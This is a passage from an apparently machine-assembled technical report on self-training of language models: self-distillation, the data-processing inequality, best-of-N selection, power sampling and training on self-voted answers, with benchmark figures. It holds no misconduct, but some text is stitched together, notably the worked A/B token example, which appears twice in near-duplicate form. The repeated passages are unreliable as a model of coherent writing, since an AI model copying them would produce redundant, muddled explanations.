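The HumanEval gain is one problem out of 164, and the ToolAlpaca loss is four tasks out of 68. The experiment was also not a close replication. The code training set had only 120 problems, and Jin and colleagues always took the most likely token at test time, so extra variety at forks couldn't help. On the training questions they checked, the trained model scored the same as the original or slightly worse, so memorising the training set doesn't explain the losses.

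Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, tested the method on software agents, which edit files and run commands to fix bugs in real projects. Qwen3.5-4B's score rose from 44.2% to 47.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the tests reached 48.0%.

The agents generated their training attempts at temperature 1.0 with top-p 1.0, so the lock-and-fork theory predicts no average effect. One attempt at each of 500 tasks gives a score with a standard error of about two points, so the gain may be partly noise. Repeated training on the same attempts could also have contributed. Light and colleagues also chose training tasks on which the original model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so a test suite helped select the tasks, though not the attempts.

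Training on unfiltered answers may not be enough to improve a model, and *Self-Verified Distillation* reports that it can lower performance. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), self-distillation on code improved performance only with a strict filter. With a lenient filter, it matched the control. Related methods train a model to imitate the predictions it makes when given correct answers or feedback. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains from two such methods did not consistently carry over to unseen problems.

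Zhang and colleagues also tested their trained models outside competitive programming. Both 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their original scores in mathematics, general programming, code understanding and general knowledge. Smaller models changed more. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems and from 47.5% to 31.7% on shell scripting. Qwen3-4B-Thinking rose from 43.0% to 52.4% on a test of working out a program's input.

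### New knowledge or better access

The rise in hard-problem pass@5 from 31.1% to 54.1% doesn't establish new knowledge, because five samples are too few to show what the original model could produce. In the ten-lock example, the original model solves the problem that needs the third approach only 7% of the time, but 64 samples would include a working solution with 99% probability. A test for new knowledge would compare the trained model's new solutions with hundreds or thousands of samples from the original. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison, and they describe the gains as latent capability that training makes usable.

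*Phantom Gains* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for self-training that selects answers, including by majority vote. The original model could already solve every problem that a trained model newly solved with one sample, if it was given several samples. But only nine problems were informative, and the result may not apply to self-training on raw code outputs.

Simple self-distillation also uses some information from outside the model. People chose the programming problems and wrote the prompts. The prompts for the instruct models asked for Python code in a marked block. After training, Llama often used this format for AIME math questions too, answering with a block of code instead of a number, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 4.7% to 0.3%.

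Choosing the settings also adds information. Zhang and colleagues searched for good temperatures and truncation limits using scores on LiveCodeBench v6, which is also the benchmark for their main result. Picking the best of 100 settings conveys at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. That is far too little to contain solutions to the problems, but it can indicate how much to flatten the distribution at forks and how many unlikely tokens to remove. The 8.5-point gain on the older problem set suggests that the chosen settings also help outside the benchmark used in the search.

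## Why no new information enters, and why training can still help

Code models can improve by training only on programs they generated themselves. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, which implies that a model retrained on samples can't carry more information about the world than the model that generated them. The theorem limits only information, and a test score also depends on how well a model uses the information it has.

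### What the data-processing inequality proves

Mutual information, written I(X; Z), measures how much knowing Z reduces the entropy of X. Here X stands for the facts that decide which answers are correct, and Z for the model's parameters. Researchers often count information in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds and equals 0.69 nats. Raw self-training forms a chain:

facts about the world → model → samples → retrained model

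Each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. For example, the samples depend on the facts only through what the model has learned.

Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally likely to be right, which gives one bit of uncertainty. On questions like this, the model's favoured answer is right 80% of the time. Knowing the favourite reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the model carries 0.28 bits about the question. If it gives its favourite in 90% of samples, one sample is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and carries 0.17 bits. A model that learns about the question only from this sample can't carry more than that. A thousand samples would almost certainly reveal the favourite and raise the limit to 0.28 bits, which is the most that any number of samples could provide.

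Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to self-training. With Z′ for the retrained model, the proof takes three steps:

1. The information that both models carry together splits in two ways, so I(X; Z) + I(X; Z′ | Z) = I(X; Z′) + I(X; Z | Z′). The bar means "once we know".
2. Once we know Z, the retrained model depends only on random draws, which have no connection with the facts. So I(X; Z′ | Z) = 0.
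3. This leaves I(X; Z′) = I(X; Z) − I(X; Z | Z′). Mutual information is never negative, so I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z).

The proof holds for any network and any training algorithm. It also covers self-selected training, because votes and confidence scores come from the model itself. Like the zero-average identity for gradient steps, it describes an average, so random drift may still leave the retrained model with the right answer to a single question.

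Li and colleagues go further and predict that such a loop will collapse. The inequality alone doesn't support this, since it allows the information to stay the same. A loss needs another cause, such as small samples or imperfect training. Their example is a judge model that inferred its own criteria and trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. It accepted fewer and fewer of the same responses until it rejected nearly all of them. The judge drifted, but a judge can become stricter and still rank responses in the same order, so the falling acceptance rate doesn't show how much information it lost.

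### How outside information gets in

Few real training runs are completely closed. Li and colleagues extend the inequality to runs that also use an outside signal S:

I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z)

The last term is the information S provides about the facts beyond what the model already contains. Such signals can enter in several ways, some easy to overlook.

| Route | Example | Most it can add |
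|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A question that mentions Marie Curie's two Nobel Prizes | The facts in the prompts |
| Filters | A test suite that passes or fails each program | 1 bit per program |
| Stopping on a test score | Keeping the best of 16 saved versions of the model | 4 bits in total |
| New documents | A news report in the prompt | The contents of the report |
| Tools | A web search during an answer | Whatever the search returns |

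The actual amounts of information are often smaller. If 5% of a model's programs pass their tests, each pass-or-fail result carries only 0.29 bits on average. But a filter applied to thousands of answers can still add far more information than the choice of a stopping point.

Li and colleagues also count a fixed judge as an outside signal. But if the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, it can restore only information that later versions have lost. No later version can contain more information than the starting model did, because all of it still comes from that model.

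### Training on a supplied passage

Suppose a team wins a championship after a model's training data ends, and the model gives that team a probability of 0.02 when a user asks who won. Raw self-training does not, on average, raise this probability. With a news report in the prompt, the model names the team with probability 0.90. Those answers contain information from the report, so the model can then train on them without the report in the prompt. The average first step raises the team's logit by η(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.88η.

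Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, show mathematically why the passage matters. They wanted to teach a model a new answer, the target, without overfitting. One idea is to let the model continue writing after the target and then train on both the target and the continuation. The average loss is

−ln p(target | question) + KL(p(continuation | question, target) ‖ p(continuation | question, target))

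The two distributions in the second term are identical, so the term is zero and only the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the target continuation remains. The average gradient of that loss is also zero, because the continuation is an exact sample from the model. Qi and colleagues conclude that a model can't improve on its own without external input. Their proof is narrower than this conclusion, because it doesn't cover samples that the model has selected or drawn with altered settings.

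If the model sees a relevant passage while it writes the continuation, the two distributions differ and the second term no longer vanishes. Qi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat with passages written by GPT-4. The model learned the new answers almost perfectly with or without a passage, since the target was in the training data. On rephrased and related questions from one dataset, it scored 55.5% with passages and 46.0% without. This benefit depended on drawing new samples as the model changed. When all the samples came from the original model, it scored 53.3% with passages and 53.8% without.

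In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model turn a supplied text into its own training data. Their method, SEAL, prompts Qwen2.5-7B to list implications of a short passage, fine-tunes the model on them, and then has it answer questions about the passage without seeing it. Before this, SEAL uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to write implications that lead to better answers.

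| Training data | Accuracy after one passage (%) | Accuracy after 200 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, although it contained the answers. The implications the model wrote could add no facts beyond the passage and what the model already knew, so they must have helped by presenting that information in a form or amount better suited to training. The further gain from reinforcement learning relied on another outside source, the reference questions about the passages that were used to compute the reward. When the model learned passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

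Extra context adds information only if it changes what the model learns from. Adhinarta and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with self-distillation, training a student copy of a model to imitate a teacher copy that sees the solution. The teacher ran in its reasoning mode and the student in normal mode. Qwen3-8B's average score in normal mode rose from 19.3% to 33.1% when the teacher saw the correct solution, to 33.2% when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6% when the teacher saw no solution. With the teacher's reasoning mode off, scores stayed between 19% and 21%. The gain came from the reasoning mode, and the students had mostly learned to reason in their answers, which became about three to six times longer.

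### Why scores can rise without new information

In the two-answer example, the model has 0.28 bits of information per question, but a single sample is right only 74% of the time. Training it to always give its more probable answer would raise accuracy to 80% without adding information, because random sampling had hidden some of the information the model already had. Without outside information, no further training could be expected to raise accuracy above 80%.

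Limited computation can keep a model from using much of the information it already has. Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out. Such an observer could get the answer to "What is 47 × 36?" from the question alone. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may fail to give the product immediately but reach it in steps: 47 × 30 = 1,410, 47 × 6 = 282, and 1,410 + 282 = 1,692.

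Suppose the model gives 1,692 with probability 0.15 when it answers at once, and gets each of the three steps right with probability 0.97. The model can then train on the results of its own reasoning:

1. It solves the problem in steps many times and keeps only the final answers. About 91% of them (0.97³) are 1,692.
2. It trains to give these answers straight after the question. The average first step raises the logit of 1,692 by η(0.91 − 0.15) = 0.76η.
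3. If training fits the answers fully, the immediate answer is right with probability 0.91.

The model's accuracy when answering immediately is now six times higher, but it could already reach this answer by working through the steps. Training stored the results of that computation, including the 9% of answers that were wrong. Learning this one product doesn't mean the model can multiply other numbers without working through the steps.

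The product is an example of the hidden knowledge that Huang and colleagues describe. The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* gives another example, from chess. A chess engine's moves follow from the rules, so a record of its games contains no information beyond the rules. A language model trained on the record can still learn to play well without searching, because the engine has already done the search.

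In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B reason twice about each of 39,279 questions with fixed options, and averaged the probabilities it gave the options at the end. They then trained the same model to give those averaged probabilities immediately, without reasoning first. They used no reference answers to make these targets, but they did use a labelled set of questions to choose which saved version of the model to keep.

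On about 11,000 test questions, the original model scored 73.8% without reasoning and 79.5% with it. The trained model scored 79.2% without reasoning. Part of the gain may come from a difference in format, since the original model wrote out its answers, while the researchers took the trained model's answers from the probabilities it gave each option. On new questions where they used option probabilities for both models, training added about seven points.

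Training stored some kinds of reasoning much better than others. On tasks such as recognising a speaker's intention or emotion, it recovered most of the gain from reasoning. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult exam-style questions, it recovered a quarter or less. Duan and colleagues suggest that judging an intention mainly means weighing the evidence for each option, whereas the exam questions need intermediate results that the model can't compute in a single pass. Questions the model wrote for itself were little use as training data, because it could already answer them without reasoning and couldn't reliably check harder ones.

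Comparing sources of training text also helps separate hidden ability from new information. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on text generated without any prompt. A model's own text helped most, and text from closely related models helped more than text from stronger models with different training. If the benefit came from information in the text, the stronger models' text should have helped more. The researchers conclude that this kind of self-training amplifies what a model already knows.

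### When checking is easier than answering

A model may also recognise correct answers more reliably than it produces them. Checking a finished sudoku for repeated digits, for example, is easier than solving one. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and then checks its answers, accepting 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 36% + 18% = 54% of all its answers, and two-thirds of those are right. Fine-tuning on the accepted answers can move accuracy from 40% towards 67%. No outside information enters, because the ability to check was already in the model. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, only 40% of the accepted answers would be right, the same as before filtering.

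Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap. In the example, it is 27 percentage points. They measured the gap before any fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can raise scores just by teaching a model the expected answer format. They sampled 128 answers per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model then judged its own answers by labelling them correct or incorrect, scoring them with an explanation, or comparing them in a knockout tournament.

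On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly all of these methods, even though they solved some of the problems. For larger models, the researchers also divided the gap by the room for improvement, which gives 27/60, or about 44%, in the example. With some checking methods, this relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining. Results on trivia questions and small 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles were very different:

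| Qwen-2 model | Trivia accuracy (%) | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy (%) | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The trivia results fit the data-processing argument. A model that has never learned a fact can't recognise it either, so more computation doesn't help. In theory, a sudoku answer is easy to check using the rules, but only the largest models could apply them well enough to benefit.

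Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle of answering, checking and fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds in models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models had lost some correct but rare answers. We would expect this if each model had a limited amount of hidden knowledge. But a gap of zero shows only that one checking method no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Combining two methods raised the gap of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 5.3 to 7.7 points before any fine-tuning, so a single method can miss errors that the model can detect.

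### Whether a deduced conclusion is new knowledge

A mathematician who proves a theorem from known axioms learns something, even though in information theory the theorem adds no information to the axioms. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to argue that the classical measures miss something important. They also point to AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of board games and became superhuman by playing against itself. They propose a measure called epiplexity for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase both epiplexity and the "usable" information that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*.

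A deduced conclusion is new knowledge in the ordinary sense, and the data-processing inequality doesn't contradict this. This report uses a narrower sense, in which a conclusion is new only if the starting model couldn't have reached it even with many samples or much computation. AlphaZero also had an outside check, because the rules of a game determine who has won. A language model that reasons in ordinary text lacks such a check unless it uses something like a proof checker, so it can store a faulty deduction as easily as a sound one.

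This reply is weaker when stored results make much longer deductions possible. Suppose a conclusion takes 1,000 steps and the model gets each step right with probability 0.98. It would succeed about once in 600 million attempts. If training let it replace every ten steps with one equally reliable step, the deduction would take 100 steps and succeed 13% of the time. Under any realistic limit on samples, the model would have gained new knowledge without new information. But ten steps in a row are all correct only 82% of the time, so the model would need a vote or some other check to remove most of the errors before storing the results. Duan and colleagues also found small gains on difficult exam questions, which suggests that a model often can't compress that much computation into a single step.

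## Training towards the most probable whole answer

A language model can score a given answer more easily than it can find its most probable answer, so it can sample several answers and train on the highest-scoring ones. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang et al.) bases a theory of self-training on this difference. The score is a self-reward, which in the simplest case is the log-probability the model assigns to the whole answer. Training on this score raises accuracy only if probable answers also tend to be correct.

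In the theory, a model counts as sharpened only if, on almost all questions, it gives almost all its probability to the starting model's most probable answer. This definition is narrower than any shift towards answers that were already probable. In practice, raising the most probable answer's probability above 0.5 is enough for the model to produce it by choosing the most probable token at each step. A whole answer can't be more probable than any token in it, so each of its tokens also has a probability above 0.5.

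### Two training methods

Best-of-N fine-tuning works as follows:

1. Sample N answers to each question from the starting model.
2. Keep the answer with the highest log-probability.
3. Fine-tune the model on the answers kept.

The alternative is reinforcement learning, with log-probability as the reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let P be the starting model's probabilities, Q the trained model's, and β the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

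Σ Q ln P − β Σ Q ln(Q / P) = −β Σ Q ln(Q / P^(1 + 1/β))

Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is −β times the KL divergence between Q and the rescaled distribution P^(1 + 1/β), so it is greatest when the two match. Ideal training therefore replaces each whole answer's probability with that probability to the power 1 + 1/β, rescaled so that the total is 1. The power is 2 when β = 1 and 4 when β = 1/3. As β approaches zero, the probability of the most probable answer approaches 1.

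### Coverage and exploration

Best-of-N selection can find the most probable answer only if that answer is among the samples. Fifty samples include an answer with a probability of 0.1 99.5% of the time, but an answer with a probability of 0.001 only 5% of the time. The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to one over the probability.

Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, C, the average over questions of 1/P(most probable answer). If that probability is 0.5 on half the questions and 0.001 on the other half, C is 501, almost entirely because of the second half. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that draws a fixed number of samples per question and sees only their probabilities needs a total of at least about

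C × ln(number of candidate models) / ε²

samples, ignoring smaller factors. Here ε is the share of questions on which training may fail, so halving it quadruples the cost. Best-of-N fine-tuning nearly matches this bound, provided the network can represent the distribution of selected answers. In that sense it is optimal. A variant that draws more samples on harder questions needs only about 1/ε in place of 1/ε².

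Optimality here concerns how much sampling it takes to reach the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Long answers can require an enormous amount of sampling. If the most probable answer has 500 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, its probability is about 7 × 10⁻¹², and C would exceed 10¹¹. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results that accept answers with nearly the highest log-probability, which requires much weaker coverage.

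Exploration can remove the dependence on coverage. The learner samples from the model as it trains and receives a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers. This helps when the scores of a few answers predict the scores of others. In the paper's example, a weighted sum of d known features determines each answer's probability. Once the learner has scored enough varied answers, it can work out the weights and identify the best answer without having sampled it. The number of samples grows polynomially with d, whereas best-of-N fine-tuning can need exponentially many.

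This proof requires the most probable answer to exceed every other answer's probability by a fixed factor. Huang and colleagues call the example stylised because anyone who knew the model's weights could sharpen it just by multiplying them by a constant. They did not test exploration on language models.

### Results from best-of-N selection

The experiments tested selection with up to 50 samples per question, on seven models and six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and science. Choosing the answer with the highest log-probability beat plain sampling for every pair of model and task. It did not always beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, but it did so on at least one task for every model. Most of the gain came within 10 to 20 samples.

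With 50 samples, the models nearly always produced at least one correct answer. This is weaker evidence of good coverage than it seems, because four of the six tasks were multiple-choice or true-or-false, where 50 guesses would do as well. Producing a correct answer also doesn't show that the samples included the most probable answer.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on the selected answers. The table compares plain samples from each trained model with greedy decoding from the starting model. The accuracy gains are relative, so a rise from 50% to 55% would count as a 10% gain.

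| Model | Task | Gain in accuracy (%) | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH (competition problems) | 19.2 ± 2.4 | 48.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logic) | 12.5 ± 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8 ± 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9 ± 5.6 | 5.7 |

These cases are favourable because the researchers chose pairs for which selection had already worked well and reported the best saved version from each training run. Mistral-7B first became much worse and took about 90% of its training steps to recover.

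### Raising whole answers to a power

The reinforcement-learning optimum is called the power distribution. Its exponent, 1 + 1/β, is usually written α. Sampling at temperature 1/α applies the same power to each token separately, which gives a different distribution.

Suppose an answer can begin with token A, which has a probability of 0.4 and only one possible completion, or token B, which has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely completions. The answer starting with A has a probability of 0.4, and each answer starting with B has 0.06. With α = 2, the two methods give opposite preferences:

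| | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Squared token probabilities | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Squared whole-answer probabilities | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Suppose a model begins its answer with token A with probability 0.4, which always leads to the same answer, and with token B with probability 0.6, which leads to ten equally likely answers. The answer beginning with A is the most probable, at 0.4 compared with 0.06 for each of the others. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the token probabilities and renormalizes them, which lowers the probability of that answer from 0.4 to 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.31. Squaring and renormalizing the probabilities of whole answers instead raises it to 0.4² / (0.4² + 10 × 0.06²) ≈ 0.82.

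*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) expresses the difference as a factor for each token. The power distribution multiplies a token's low-temperature weight by the sum of P(completion)^α over everything that could follow it. In the example, this factor is 1 for A and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for B, which changes the odds tenfold in A's favour. A rule that uses only the next token's probability cannot supply this factor. The factor should help the model reason if uncertainty about what follows is a sign that the model has made a mistake.

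### Sampling without training

Exact sampling from the power distribution would require adding up P^α over every possible answer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used an approximate method that avoids the sum:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The sampler picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it.
3. It keeps or rejects the new version according to how P^α compares for the two versions, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each one.
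4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block.

With α = 4 and equally likely proposals, the sampler always accepts a version more probable than the current one, and accepts a version half as probable 1 time in 16. The method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du compared it with reinforcement learning that used reference answers to mathematics problems. MATH500 is a standard set of 500 competition problems.

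| Model | Test | Plain sampling (%) | Low temperature (%) | Power sampling (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
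| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovered about 87% of what reinforcement learning gained on MATH500, without any training or reference answers. But sampling at low temperature recovered 67% and 54%, so targeting whole answers added 6 to 8 percentage points of accuracy. The Phi comparison is less informative, because reinforcement learning barely improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at code. Power sampling's answers on MATH500 also stayed varied. With many samples per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved as many problems with power sampling as with plain sampling, and more than after reinforcement learning.

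Fine-tuning on the power sampler's output can move the extra computation into training. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sampler's solutions to 500 training problems. With plain sampling, the model's MATH500 accuracy rose from 50.8% to 64.3%, still below the untrained model's 68.3% at a low temperature. At a low temperature, the trained model reached 72.2%, about the same as the untrained model with the power sampler (71.4%).

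### Testing the power distribution as a target

Good results from a power sampler don't prove that the power distribution is responsible, because the sampler's outputs may not follow that distribution. Talwar and colleagues found that the outputs of three such samplers don't follow it with a realistic amount of compute. As α rose, Karan and Du's method got stuck on whatever probable text it had already found. Ji and colleagues' estimate of the continuation factor depended almost entirely on the single most probable trial continuation.

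The third sampler, from *Power-SMC* (2026), generates many candidate answers in parallel, dropping some and copying others along the way. With 64 candidates, the weight was effectively concentrated on about eight of them within 64 tokens. Raising α from 1.5 to 4 hardly changed the probability of the answers it produced, although the true power distribution would have shifted.

Talwar and colleagues then replaced the sampler's statistical weights with a crude rule. Every 64 tokens, they kept the four most probable of 16 partial answers and copied them. This "repeated selection" recovered nearly all of Power-SMC's gain on MATH500, which suggests that these methods work by searching for probable text.

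To test the power distribution itself, they trained models towards it by reinforcement learning with log-probability as the reward. They used a temperature of 1/α in both training and testing, so the model had to learn only the continuation factor. They raised α in stages from 1.5 to 4. Because the trained model assigns explicit probabilities, they could directly track its progress towards the target.

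| MATH500 accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Qwen2.5-7B (base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 73.1 | 38.9 | 39.0 |
| Low temperature | 75.4 | 41.7 | 63.1 |
| Power-SMC | 76.9 | 46.6 | 70.6 |
| Repeated selection | 76.9 | 45.6 | 70.0 |
| Trained towards the power distribution | 78.4 | 43.6 | did not converge |

Training gave the best result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although lowering the temperature accounted for 2.3 of the 5.3 points gained. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the same model rose from 35.9% to 41.0%. The weaker Phi model gained only 1.9 points over low temperature on MATH500, less than it gained from either form of search, and it gained nothing on GPQA. These training runs used one random seed, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, getting closer to the power distribution did not reliably produce better answers, even though the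 theory behind the samplers suggests it should.

### Mild and strong sharpening

Talwar and colleagues also varied α for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Mild sharpening (α = 1.5) raised pass@k for large k above the original model's, while stronger sharpening lowered it. To see how both can happen, suppose a question has one correct answer with probability 0.05, one common mistake with probability 0.15, and 800 rare mistakes with probability 0.001 each.

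| α | Correct answer | Common mistake | Rare mistakes together | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Sharpening first makes the correct answer more likely because it removes the rare mistakes. Once they are nearly gone, the correct answer loses probability to the common mistake. Tomihari and Sato prove that, as α increases, accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability under the current power distribution. Accuracy therefore rises as long as correct answers have above-average log-probability, but that average also rises with α. In a network with random weights, where probability is unrelated to correctness, power sampling produced more probable text but accuracy stayed at zero.

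The same α can also have a mild effect on one question and an extreme effect on another. With α = 4, an answer that is 1 nat more probable than another has its advantage multiplied by e³, or about 20, while a gap of 10 nats gives a multiplier of e³⁰, or about 10¹³. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) identifies this as one reason why power sampling can harm majority voting. The other is that power sampling treats different solutions with the same final answer as competing alternatives. If B's ten completions in the earlier example all reached the correct result, B would win a vote before sharpening and lose it afterwards. Power sampling lowered the accuracy of majority voting in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points.

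### Why the most probable answer may be too short

Training failed on the Qwen2.5-7B base model because its answers became very short. This happened because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so adding a token can never raise the product. A long solution can be the most probable answer only if the model is nearly certain of almost every token, or very unlikely to stop early.

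Suppose a model skips its working on 1% of attempts, and the most probable direct answer is then four tokens long, with a probability of 0.9 for each token. Its total probability is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.0066. The best full solution has 300 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.97, so its total probability is 0.97³⁰⁰, or about 0.0001. The direct answer is therefore about 60 times as probable as the best full solution, even though the model shows its working 99% of the time. With α = 4, direct answers would have more than 99.9% of the probability. If they are mostly guesses, accuracy would also collapse.

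A model's most probable output can be very untypical. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) reports an earlier finding by Stahlberg and Byrne that, on one translation task, up to half of the most probable translations were empty. In *MAP's not dead yet* (2023), GPT-2's most probable continuation was empty for 29% of 1,571 short stories, although the model gave the empty text an average probability of only about 0.0005. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which almost never happens.

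Huang and colleagues saw the same bias in best-of-N selection. The accuracy of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on GSM8K fell with more samples because selection favoured short answers that left out the reasoning. The answers in Karan and Du's work grew slightly, from an average of 600 tokens to 679. Talwar and colleagues argue that samplers avoid the collapse because they don't reach the power distribution. They also suggest that instruct models avoid it because chat training has taught them a suitable length.

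Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes the direct penalty on length. For the Qwen2.5-7B base model, choosing among low-temperature samples by average log-probability gave 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 62.6% for total log-probability and 63.1% with no selection. But averaging can favour long answers. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) finds that tokens become more predictable towards the end of a response, which raises the average for longer ones. Another option is to compare only answers of equal length. In the GPT-2 experiment, the most probable continuations were good when the length was fixed.

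### Partial sharpening with a length correction

*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports larger and more consistent gains from training towards the power distribution, including on base models. In this method, the model being trained writes 16 candidate answers in blocks. A frozen copy of the starting model scores each block, and the scores determine which candidates continue and how much weight each finished answer gets in training. Once a candidate ends, the method keeps lowering its score at the average rate of the unfinished ones, so stopping early brings no advantage.

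| MATH500 accuracy (%) | Before, T = 1 | Before, T = 0.25 | After, T = 1 | After, T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.3 | 70.1 | 73.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 65.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | 47.1 | 47.1 | 51.5 | 49.9 |

Lowering the temperature without training again gives much of the gain seen at T = 1. With both versions of each model at T = 0.25, the gains are 8.4, 3.5 and 2.8 points, each with a standard error of about 2.9. The result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the best supported, since two further training runs scored 79.5% and 81.3%. The third model had already learned from reference answers, and lowering its temperature did not raise its MATH500 score. Its gain at T = 1 therefore suggests that sharpening whole answers can help where sharpening individual tokens can't.

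Training moved the models only part of the way towards matching sampling at T = 0.25. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues estimated the effective exponent from token probabilities before and after training. An exponent of 1 means no change, and 4 means a full match. The exponent reached 2.02 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the scoring model instead of a frozen copy. It was between 1.19 and 1.28 when they added an anchor, a term that keeps each token's distribution near the scoring model's at T = 0.25.

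Models that were already sharp needed the anchor. One such model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gained only 0.6 points on MATH500 from a lower temperature. Training it without the anchor reduced its accuracy from 49.3% to 47.8%, and the share of problems it solved within four attempts from 69.5% to 63.0%. With the anchor, accuracy rose to 52.5% and the share solved within four attempts stayed close to 69.5%.

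The length correction and the incomplete sharpening could both explain why these base models improved while the one in Talwar and colleagues' experiment collapsed. But the experiments also used different models and training losses, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered. Training was also unstable in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), where reinforcement learning towards a sharpened distribution helped at first and then collapsed, while rewards for solving the task gave consistently better results.

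## Training on answers chosen by the model's own votes or confidence

With a log-probability reward, solutions that reach the same result in different words compete with each other. A majority vote avoids this by counting only final answers, and training then reinforces the solutions that reached the most common one. Other methods reward the solutions whose tokens the model had the highest confidence in. Neither approach uses a reference answer, so both are self-selected training.

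### Turning votes and confidence into rewards

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called their method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Each round works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and finds the most common one.
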